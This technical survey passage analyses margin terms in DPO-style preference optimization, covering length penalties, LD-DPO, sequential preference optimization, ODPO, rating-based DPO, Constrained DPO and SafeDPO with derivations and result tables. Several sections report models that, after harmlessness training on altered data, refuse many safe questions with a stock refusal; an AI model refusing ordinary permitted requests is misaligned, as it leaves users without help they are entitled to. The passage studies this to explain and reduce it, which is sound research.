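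Values of the length coefficient transfer badly from one study to another. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) settled on 0.003 after tuning on validation data. Park and colleagues used 0.05 to train the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 on UltraFeedback. Average answer length fell only from 276 tokens to 269, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 6.48 to 6.50.

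In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found a far larger effect at a much smaller value, 0.02. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. The answers of a model with half a billion parameters shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference model's, and a reward model scored them lower than the reference model's. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, higher than under DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as the pressure on length shifting to another surface feature.

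Alpha was therefore lowered to 0.005. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised the average response length from 310 tokens to 378, and the penalty brought it back to 317. For the smaller model, the penalty removed 77% of the length that DPO had added.

### Length and quality in the same labels

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, but labellers may also like length for its own sake. In MultiPref, when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, labellers preferred the longer one in 73% of judgments. This figure doesn't separate preference for better content from preference for length itself.

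Ferrara and colleagues show that the labels also can't distinguish a real benefit of length from a bias that all annotators share. Their model assumes that each annotator judges a response by its quality plus a personal bias towards long responses. Adding a constant to the quality of every long response and subtracting the same constant from every annotator's bias leaves every predicted judgment unchanged, so collecting more of these labels wouldn't help.

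The right value of alpha also depends on whether labellers' preference for longer responses is a bias. Suppose labellers treat 100 extra tokens as worth 0.6 in reward. If that is entirely bias, an alpha of 0.006 removes it. If the extra tokens really are worth 0.6, the same alpha stops the model from learning a useful preference. The loss is identical in both cases, so a developer has to decide which applies or find other evidence, such as judgments from people known to be unbiased.

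Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, puts a bias term in the same place as the length penalty but learns its size during training. It removed about half the length that DPO had added. This result is not an estimate of the true bias, because the term's final size depends on the starting point and on how fast each part of the system learns.

They argue that the fixed penalty of 0.005 overcorrected. DPO models predicted annotators' choices 9 to 13 percentage points better on pairs with a large difference in length than on other pairs, while the penalized models did 4 points worse on those pairs than on the others. This suggests that the penalized models slightly favor short answers. The measure is rough, however, because even DPO predicted only 52% of judgments on pairs of similar length in closely related runs.

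### Answers that need to be long

A linear penalty is the same for a token of padding as for a token in a proof. If a correct solution has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 200, a penalty with $\alpha = 0.01$ favours the wrong one by 8. The target implicit gap then favours the correct solution only if more than 99.97% of labellers choose it.

Length penalties cause a related difficulty in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small multiple of its length and a wrong answer 0. This reward often makes models worse, and the paper attributes part of the harm to a penalty that doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Preference pairs are less affected because the loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so a hard problem with two long solutions incurs almost no penalty.

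The derivation works for any penalty that a program can compute, so a developer could penalize only the tokens above a limit, or set a different alpha for each type of prompt. The preference labels don't justify these choices, so the developer needs separate reasons for them. Some developers may want longer answers. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models to be more or less verbose by changing the sign of the margin from a learned verbosity reward.

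### Discounting the extra tokens

In MultiPref, annotators favoured Markdown and length about equally, yet DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and barely changed its use of Markdown. This suggests that DPO amplifies length beyond the annotators' preference for it. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the way DPO scores whole responses. Longer responses have lower probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability grows as that probability shrinks.

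This argument is weaker than it looks, because training changes the parameters through the log-probabilities. The gradient of the loss has the same size with respect to the winner's log-probability and the loser's, whatever their lengths. The only remaining effect of length is that a longer response contributes more tokens to the sum that gives its log-probability.

Their method, LD-DPO, discounts the surplus. If the shorter response in a pair has $l$ tokens, the log-probability of each response becomes

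$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{t \le l} \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t > l} \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it alpha). At $\lambda = 1$ this is DPO, and at $\lambda = 0$ the tokens after the shorter response's length don't count at all.

*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes out the full loss and applies the discount only to the trained model's probability, not the reference model's. This gives LD-DPO a built-in length margin. Suppose the winner is 100 tokens longer and both models initially give each extra token a log-probability of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ starts at $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 5$, the same as with a length penalty of 0.05 per token. LD-DPO also halves the gradient through the extra tokens, which a length penalty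 does not do. If an implementation discounted both models' probabilities, training would start with the halved gradient but no length margin.

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and compared LD-DPO with DPO and with a length penalty of $\alpha = 0.05$. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average tokens in brackets.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length penalty | LD-DPO |
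|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 6.6% (220) | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 8.4% (167) | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 7.6% (173) | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 12.1% (155) |
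| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 40.9% (356) |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six cases. The penalty beat DPO in four of them but lowered the MT-Bench score in five.

The comparison was uneven, however. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ and found a different best value for each model, between 0.3 and 0.6 for the three chat and instruct models. For the length penalty, they used the same alpha for every model, and it was more than ten times the value that the 2025 study chose by validation. Tuning the penalty might make the difference much smaller.

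LD-DPO also requires choosing a value for $\lambda$. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, results were best at $\lambda = 0.5$ and got worse at lower values. Liu and colleagues attribute this decline to losing real preferences that the extra text expresses.

Another option is to average the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does with a beta of 5. Each token in a 50-token answer then has the same coefficient as in DPO with a beta of 0.1, and each token in a 500-token answer has a tenth of that. Both averaging and LD-DPO lose the link to the RLHF optimum, because the quantity in the loss is no longer the reward for which the trained model is optimal. The explicit penalty keeps that link, and its alpha is the reward deducted for each token.

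## An earlier aligned model as the added reward: sequential preference optimization

A model already trained with DPO on one objective can supply a reward for that objective, because its implicit reward can score any response. Zhou and colleagues took the margin for their safety experiments from such a model. In *Sequential Preference Optimization* (SPO), Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train one model on several sets of labels in turn. Each round takes its margin from the earlier rounds, so SPO needs no separate reward model.

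### The loss for the second round

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference model, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards for the first and second objectives. The first round uses ordinary DPO to turn $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round starts from $\pi_1$ and uses labels for $R_2$, so $R_2$ is now the labelled objective and $R_1$ the added one.

Lou and colleagues want the second round to maximize $R_2$ without moving far from $\pi_1$ and without letting the average $R_1$ fall below a threshold. Lagrange multipliers, which put a price on breaking each constraint, turn this into

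$$\max_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_2(x,y) + \alpha R_1(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the price of $R_1$ and has nothing to do with the length coefficient. Write $s_k$ for the implicit reward of $\pi_k$ measured against $\pi_{k-1}$. The usual rearrangement of the optimum then gives $R_2$, and the first round's DPO gives $R_1$:

$$R_2 = s_2 - \alpha R_1 + \beta \log Z_2(x), \qquad R_1 = s_1 + \beta \log Z_1(x)$$

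Take a pair with a winner and a loser on the second objective. Let $G_2$ be the implicit gap between them for $\pi_2$ measured against $\pi_1$, and $G_1$ the same gap for $\pi_1$ measured against $\pi_0$. Substituting $R_1$ into the first equation and subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's removes both partition functions, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(G_2 - \alpha\, G_1)\big]$$

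The margin, $\alpha G_1$, stays fixed throughout the second round, so a developer can compute it once from stored log-probabilities. Pairs on which the two objectives agree change the model more than pairs on which they conflict.

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives plain sequential DPO, which runs DPO twice and uses the first round's model as the second round's reference. Lou and colleagues use it as their control.

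In their main experiments they fix $\alpha$ at 0.1, so $R_1$ can fall below a chosen threshold. They also propose adjusting $\alpha$ during training to keep $R_1$ near that threshold.

### The same loss as MODPO

If the first round reaches its optimum, $\pi_1$ is $\pi_0$ reweighted by $\exp(R_1/\beta)$. The optimum of the second round is then

$$\pi_2^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

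The first objective gets a weight of $1+\alpha$ because $\pi_1$ already contains $R_1$ once. MODPO has the same optimum when its weights are in the ratio $1+\alpha$ to 1. If the weights are scaled to sum to one, the labelled objective gets $w = 1/(2+\alpha)$, and MODPO's beta is $\beta/(2+\alpha)$.

The losses match too. Measured from $\pi_0$, the model's total gap is $G_1 + G_2$, and

$$G_2 - \alpha\, G_1 = (G_1 + G_2) - (1+\alpha)\,G_1$$

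The right-hand side is MODPO's expression $(G - m)/w$ with these values of $w$ and beta and the implicit reward of $\pi_1$ as the added reward. The second round of SPO is therefore MODPO started from $\pi_1$ instead of $\pi_0$.

The same holds for plain sequential DPO. At $\alpha = 0$ it is MODPO with equal weights, so in theory it should already keep the first objective, and the order of the two rounds shouldn't matter. The KL penalty towards $\pi_1$ acts as a constraint that preserves earlier alignment, although Lou and colleagues describe sequential DPO as having no such constraint.

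In the drain example, answer A scores 1 point higher than B on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness. With $\beta = 0.1$, a first round on helpfulness should raise the log-odds of A against B by 10. A second round on harmlessness should lower them by 30 at $\alpha = 0$ and by 29 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Lou and colleagues use. The net changes are −20 and −19, so in theory the margin hardly matters at that value.

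The equivalence also shows two limits of SPO. A negative $\alpha$ makes no sense as a Lagrange multiplier, so the second objective never gets more than half the weight unless the developer changes beta between rounds. And because each round penalizes distance from the previous model, the effective beta relative to $\pi_0$ falls by half or more in the second round, which lets the model move further from $\pi_0$.

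### More than two rounds

For round $n$, Lou and colleagues prove by induction that, up to a term that depends only on the prompt,

$$R_n = s_n - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \alpha_k \Big[\prod_{j=k+1}^{n-1}(1-\alpha_j)\Big]\, s_k$$

The loss applies $\sigma$ to the winner's $R_n$ minus the loser's. When every $\alpha_k$ is 0.1, the coefficients in the fourth round are 0.1 for $s_3$, 0.09 for $s_2$ and 0.081 for $s_1$.

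The factors $1-\alpha_j$ prevent double counting and do not make older objectives count for less. For example, the second round's implicit reward, $s_2$, already contains $\alpha_1 R_1$, so the formula has to subtract some of $R_1$. Adding up the implicit rewards of all $n$ rounds gives objective $k$ a total weight of $1 + (n-k)\alpha_k$. After four rounds with each $\alpha_k = 0.1$, the weights from oldest to newest are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so in theory the oldest objective counts most.

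### Refusals and win rates

The main experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 26,878 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. To make the objectives conflict more, Lou and colleagues replaced the harmless response with a fixed refusal in the 19.0% of pairs that had one harmful and one harmless response. The refusal is preferred for harmlessness, and the harmful response is preferred for helpfulness. They then trained for two epochs on helpfulness and two on harmlessness.

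To see whether the refusals spread to safe questions, they asked 7B models 200 such questions from AlpacaEval during a longer second round of training. The model trained with sequential DPO refused 62.5% of them after the first epoch and between 30.5% and 46.0% after each of the next four. The model trained with SPO refused none after any epoch.

The table gives SPO's win rates against four other methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for each objective.

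| Size | Test prompts | Sequential DPO | DPO, helpfulness only | DPO, harmlessness only | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HH, helpful | 81.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| 7B | AlpacaEval | 78.0% | 47.7% | 68.6% | 64.9% |
| 7B | HH, harmless | 41.9% | 63.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 40.5% | 65.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| 13B | HH, helpful | 81.5% | 47.2% | 64.0% | 82.8% |
| 13B | AlpacaEval | 81.5% | 44.1% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
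| 13B | HH, harmless | 57.5% | 76.1% | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| 13B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54.3% | 77.6% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

SPO compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, so one would expect it to lose to some models on each. It lost to the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness at both sizes. At 7B it also lost on harmlessness to the harmlessness-only model and to sequential DPO. A parameter average of the two single-objective models also beat SPO on harmlessness, winning 58.8% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF, but SPO won 79.0% of comparisons against that average on AlpacaEval.

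At 13B, SPO beat sequential DPO even on harmlessness. Lou and colleagues explain that the larger model had overfitted and always gave extremely simple but harmless answers. Their scoring probably contributed too, because the score on harmlessness prompts averaged safety, understanding of the user's intent and language quality, so a safe but curt answer could lose on the last two. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 99.5% of safety comparisons but only 66.6% of language comparisons.

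The altered data can't explain all of the forgetting. Lou and colleagues also trained 7B models on the original pairs, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. Answers from the SPO models beat those from the sequential DPO models in about 76% of comparisons on harmlessness and in 53% to 56% on helpfulness.

### Changing alpha

Lou and colleagues repeated the second round of training for the 7B model with six values of $\alpha$ and scored the results with Safe RLHF's public reward models. The third row gives the corresponding weight on harmlessness, derived from the equivalence with MODPO.

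| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness reward | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |
| Weight on harmlessness | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Both rewards move in the expected direction, but by amounts that don't fit the theory. Going from 0 to 0.05 changes the weight by about 0.01 and raises the helpfulness reward by 5.11. Going from 0.05 to 0.7 changes the weight about ten times as much but raises the reward by only 0.60. This looks more like a threshold between sequential DPO and every version of SPO than a smooth trade-off between two rewards, which wouldn't produce such a jump.

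### Four tokens that do not conflict

A constructed test shows that a model trained with sequential DPO can forget earlier objectives even when the objectives are compatible. Lou and colleagues took 10,000 training samples and defined four objectives, each rewarding one special token. One token belongs at the start of a response, one anywhere in the first half, one anywhere in the second half and one at the end. For each objective, the winner always contains the relevant token, and the other three appear in both winners and losers with a probability of 10%. A response can contain all four tokens, so an ideal model would always include them.

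| After four rounds | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The labels for the last token don't depend on the first three, so the exact optimum of sequential DPO would keep all three. In practice, the model learned the last token and lost the others. Most responses in the fourth round lack the earlier tokens, so a network that learns to imitate the general form of the preferred responses can stop producing those tokens even though no label penalizes them.

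SPO's margin puts the earlier objectives back into the training signal. If the tokens occur independently in the two responses, then in about 18% of pairs only one response contains a given earlier token. Pairs get more weight if that response is the winner and less if it is the loser, so the net effect is a small push to keep the token.

In the version published in 2025, Lou and colleagues add that MODPO produced no responses with all four tokens. They attribute this to having very little data aligned across the four objectives. But MODPO doesn't need such data, because models trained on the other three objectives could have supplied the margin, so the result is weak evidence about MODPO.

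The benefit was smaller on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for several qualities. After four rounds, SPO beat sequential DPO in 57.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness and 57.6% on coherence. It narrowly lost on verbosity, the last objective, with 49.4%.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison with MODPO in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They report results for three objectives in sequence, namely harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. With Llama-3, MODPO and SPO both averaged 64.6 across the three scores when the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. With HelpSteer2, MODPO averaged 67.5 and SPO 65.5. With Mistral-7B, SPO led by more than four points on both datasets. Since the two methods share a loss, at least for two objectives, these differences probably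 come from the starting point, the effective weights and chance. The Llama-3 figures also appear in *OrthAlign* by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), so the two papers don't provide independent evidence on that model.

### Sequential DPO on fixed answers

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, found much less forgetting. They ran plain sequential DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four datasets and both orders of the objectives. They measured the implicit gap on held-out pairs, always relative to the original model, rather than having the models write answers.

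In theory, sequential DPO adds the two rewards, so the average gap after both rounds should equal the sum of the gaps from training on each objective alone. Their figures, shown in the table, allow a direct check. The last two columns give the gap after both rounds, depending on whether the objective named in the row came first or second.

| Dataset | Objective | Trained alone | Effect of the other alone | Sum | Came first | Came second |
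|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
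| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The result is within 15% of the predicted sum in 13 of the 16 cases, and the order usually makes little difference. On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness gap fell from 0.73 to 0.23 after the round on harmlessness. Harmlessness training alone lowers that gap by 0.51, so the fall is almost exactly what equal weights on two conflicting objectives should produce, although it looks like forgetting.

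On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second round on harmlessness doubled the average helpfulness gap, but the share of pairs with a helpfulness gap in the right direction fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The harmlessness rewards are far larger, so they outweigh the helpfulness rewards on most pairs where the two objectives disagree, even though both nominally have the same weight.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives and found them nearly perpendicular in every run. They conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of forgetting. This evidence is weak, because the gradients were just as close to perpendicular on UltraFeedback, where training on either objective strongly improved the other. Since the comparison didn't detect this clear agreement, it could also fail to detect opposition. Lin and colleagues instead attribute forgetting to interfering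 updates, and their method restricts each new round to directions that barely affect the previous objective. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this method kept harmlessness at 87.3% on Llama-3 with UltraFeedback, compared with 58.4% for SPO.

### Why the refusals spread

The two sets of results are compatible because an implicit gap compares only the two answers in a pair. A model can still favour a helpful answer over an unhelpful one while a stock refusal becomes more likely than either. Bhandari and colleagues' measure would not detect this, but the refusals would appear when the model writes its own answers.

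The altered dataset makes this outcome likely. In about 5,100 pairs, the same refusal is labelled more harmless than the other answer, and it is never labelled less harmless, so these labels imply an infinite reward gap. The first round of training stops at a finite gap in favour of helpfulness, and the second can exceed that gap and keep pushing towards the refusal for as long as training continues. SPO's finite margin doesn't remove this flaw.

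The margin can slow the model's shift toward refusals. Suppose the first round left a gap of 10 against the refusal. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a pair in which the refusal is preferred for harmlessness then starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the model was close to the point where it begins answers with an apology, this smaller weight could be enough to keep it from reaching that point. That would explain both the jump in the helpfulness reward and the absence of refusals under SPO, although Lou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

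Huang and colleagues likewise observe that models often fall back on refusal templates during safety training. Their results suggest that leaving the first objective's data out of the second round makes this worse. They ran DPO on safety and helpfulness data, built by sampling 16 answers per prompt, and compared training on the two sets in sequence with training on both at once. Harmlessness was above 99% either way, but the helpfulness win rate was 39.6% with sequential training and 54.4% with mixed data. A developer who still has the first dataset can therefore avoid some forgetting by mixing the two sets, without adding a margin.

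### Errors from the first round

SPO treats $\pi_1$ as the exact optimum for $R_1$. If the first round gets a reward gap wrong, the error enters the final target with a weight of $1+\alpha$. Suppose the first round learns that answer A leads by 2 in helpfulness on the drain question, instead of 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the final target becomes $1.1 \times 2 - 3 = -0.8$ instead of −1.9. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would still leave an error of 1, because $\pi_1$ is also the reference model. The harmlessness labels can't correct the error, since the first-round gap is fixed in the loss.

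The size of these errors depends partly on the data. Lou and colleagues used the same pairs in both rounds, so the margin scores responses that $\pi_1$ trained on. If $\pi_1$ memorized a wrong helpfulness label, the margin repeats the mistake. With a different dataset for each objective, $\pi_1$ has to score unfamiliar responses, where implicit rewards are particularly unreliable. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards tend to generalize worse than explicit reward models trained on the same data with the same loss, and they attribute the difference to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in the tokens.

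Replacing the margin in SPO with an explicit reward model's scores would remove one source of error but leave the errors in $\pi_1$ itself. Running MODPO from $\pi_0$ with the explicit reward model avoids both sources of error but requires training that model.

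## Ratings and safety labels as margins

In MODPO and sequential preference optimization, the margin adds an objective that the preference labels don't cover, such as harmlessness or brevity. Two other families of methods subtract a margin in the same place for different reasons. One bases the margin on ratings of the same quality that decides the winner. The other uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which can override people's choice of winner.

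### Offsets that grow with the rating

DPO makes no distinction between a winner that is slightly better and one that is far better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use scores for the two responses to make this distinction. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the implicit gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(G_\theta - \Delta_r)\big], \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y^+) - \text{score}(x,y^-)\big)$$

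The scores can come from people or a classifier. The function $f$ is increasing, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. When $\alpha = 0$, the loss is the same as DPO's.

The justification for ODPO's loss adds Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The winner's noisy reward is then higher than the loser's with probability $\sigma(G)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and higher by at least $\Delta_r$ with probability $\sigma(G - \Delta_r)$. ODPO maximizes the second probability, which is a reasonable objective but isn't the probability of the observed label. Unlike MODPO's derivation, the argument doesn't start from the RLHF objective.

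In the main experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. If the scores differ by $d$, the gradient weight at the start of training is $\sigma(\log d) = d/(1+d)$. A pair with $d = 0.01$ starts with a weight of about 0.01, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and a pair with $d = 2$ starts with 0.67. When $d$ is below 1, the offset is negative, so ODPO requires a smaller gap than DPO does. If the scores are probabilities from a classifier, $d$ can't exceed 1, and ODPO differs from DPO mainly in that near-ties affect training less.

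Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 14 values of beta for each method. They plotted positive sentiment against KL divergence and counted how many points on the joint Pareto front came from each method. All of them came from ODPO with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. They then trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%. The offset therefore seems to help most when data are scarce.

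The evidence on summarization is weaker. Here the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries directly. It preferred ODPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures between 0 and 1. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% clearly favours ODPO.

### One objective counted twice

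With a linear $f$, the ODPO loss has the same form as MODPO's, and its target follows from the same weighted optimum. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward gap $g$, the implicit gap should reach $g$ plus $\alpha$ times the score difference. But the score measures the same quality as the labels. If it equals the labelled reward, the target is $(1+\alpha)\,g$, which DPO would reach without a margin if beta were divided by $1+\alpha$.

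In the screw example, a linear offset with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the target gap from 1.5 to 3. This suits someone who wants to halve the KL penalty, but changing beta would be simpler. Ratings can still help when data is limited, because they show the size of a gap, which a single label can't.

A non-linear offset generally matches no reward function. Suppose three answers to one prompt score 3, 2 and 1. If the offset is the logarithm of the score gap, it is 0 between the first and second answers, 0 between the second and third, and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, between the first and third. Implicit gaps are differences between implicit rewards, so the first two must sum to the third, as the labelled reward gaps do. These offsets don't, so no model can meet all three targets. Among increasing functions, only a linear one through zero avoids this conflict for every set of scores.

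The conflict can arise only among three or more linked responses to the same prompt. Amini and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt for the film reviews, so it could not arise there, because some reward function always fits when each prompt has only one pair.

They also compared three kinds of offset on that task. The logarithm of the score difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the plain difference reached the same reward at about 1. A difference of log scores, which corresponds to a reward function, fell in between. The plain difference gives pairs with close scores a weight near 0.5. The logarithm of the difference gives them almost none, which is probably why it worked best even though it doesn't correspond to a reward function.

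### Ratings as a second measurement

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, make the double counting explicit. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating $\hat r$ to the reward in the RLHF objective with a coefficient of $\beta/\beta_1$. The usual derivation then gives a linear offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(G_\theta - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big[\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

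A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. If both coefficients are 0.1 and the ratings are exact, the optimum is the same as DPO's with a beta of 0.05.

A variant, ML-RDPO, avoids counting the objective twice. It treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap, with variance $V$, and fits the labels and the ratings together. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(G_\theta) + \frac{\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - G_\theta\big)^2}{2V}$$

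In the screw example, suppose A's rating is also higher by 1.5. The labels and ratings agree, so ML-RDPO's target stays at 1.5, while RDPO with $\beta_1 = \beta$ has a target of 3. ML-RDPO also has a finite target when a pair has only one label. With $V = 1$, a single label for A gives a target of about 1.66. Unlike RDPO, ML-RDPO can also learn from ratings and labels that cover different pairs.

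Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings speed up learning. The standard error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The ratings remove this exponential factor, and the guarantee still holds if they are somewhat noisy.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and measured how often each tuned model beat its starting point on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest average win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, Fisch and colleagues' distillation method, and two earlier methods that combine ratings with labels (RPO and MAPPO). RDPO's lead suggests that counting an objective twice does little harm in practice. They tuned $\beta_1$ on one of the models, which would correct for much of the excess weight.

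### Relabelling with a weighted reward

Safety data often contain more than preferences. PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, also labels each response as safe or unsafe, and developers can use such information to change the preference labels.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proposes Constrained DPO, which maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm of the model's answers below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into a penalty, so the reward becomes $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost, or harm, of a response. MODPO would keep the helpfulness labels and put $\lambda c$ in the margin. Constrained DPO instead scores both responses with a reward model and a cost model, samples a new winner using the Bradley-Terry probability for $r - \lambda c$, and runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. If the trained model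 is still too harmful on average, the method increases $\lambda$ and repeats the process.

In the drain example, the combined gap at $\lambda = 1$ is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the new label favors answer A 12% of the time. With unlimited data and exact scores, training on these labels produces the same model as MODPO with the corresponding weight. The value of $\lambda$ still sets how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm. Unlike MODPO, Constrained DPO also needs a reward model for helpfulness. Converting gaps to labels also loses the size of very large gaps.

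Liu and colleagues tested models based on Llama-2-7B on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with five answers to each. A cost below zero counts as safe, and the limit on average cost was zero.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (constrained PPO) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
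| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

They call $\lambda = 0.4$ the best setting because it has the higher reward of the two and meets the limit. The costs at that setting vary widely around an average barely below zero. If they are roughly normally distributed, more than two in five answers were still unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of weakness "safety compensation", because very safe answers to some prompts can make up for unsafe answers to others.

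### From a hard constraint to swapped labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average limit with a hard constraint that the model must never give an unsafe response. It expresses this constraint as a reward that equals the helpfulness reward $r$ for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. The closed-form optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ as usual, but sets the probability of every unsafe response to zero before rescaling.

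SafeDPO gets its new labels by putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, and it needs no reward or cost model. If both responses are safe, the reward gap is the ordinary helpfulness gap, so SafeDPO keeps the human label. If only one is safe, the gap is infinite and the safe response wins with probability 1, so SafeDPO swaps the labels in any pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser. If both are unsafe, the gap is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The model should never produce either response, so SafeDPO drops the pair.

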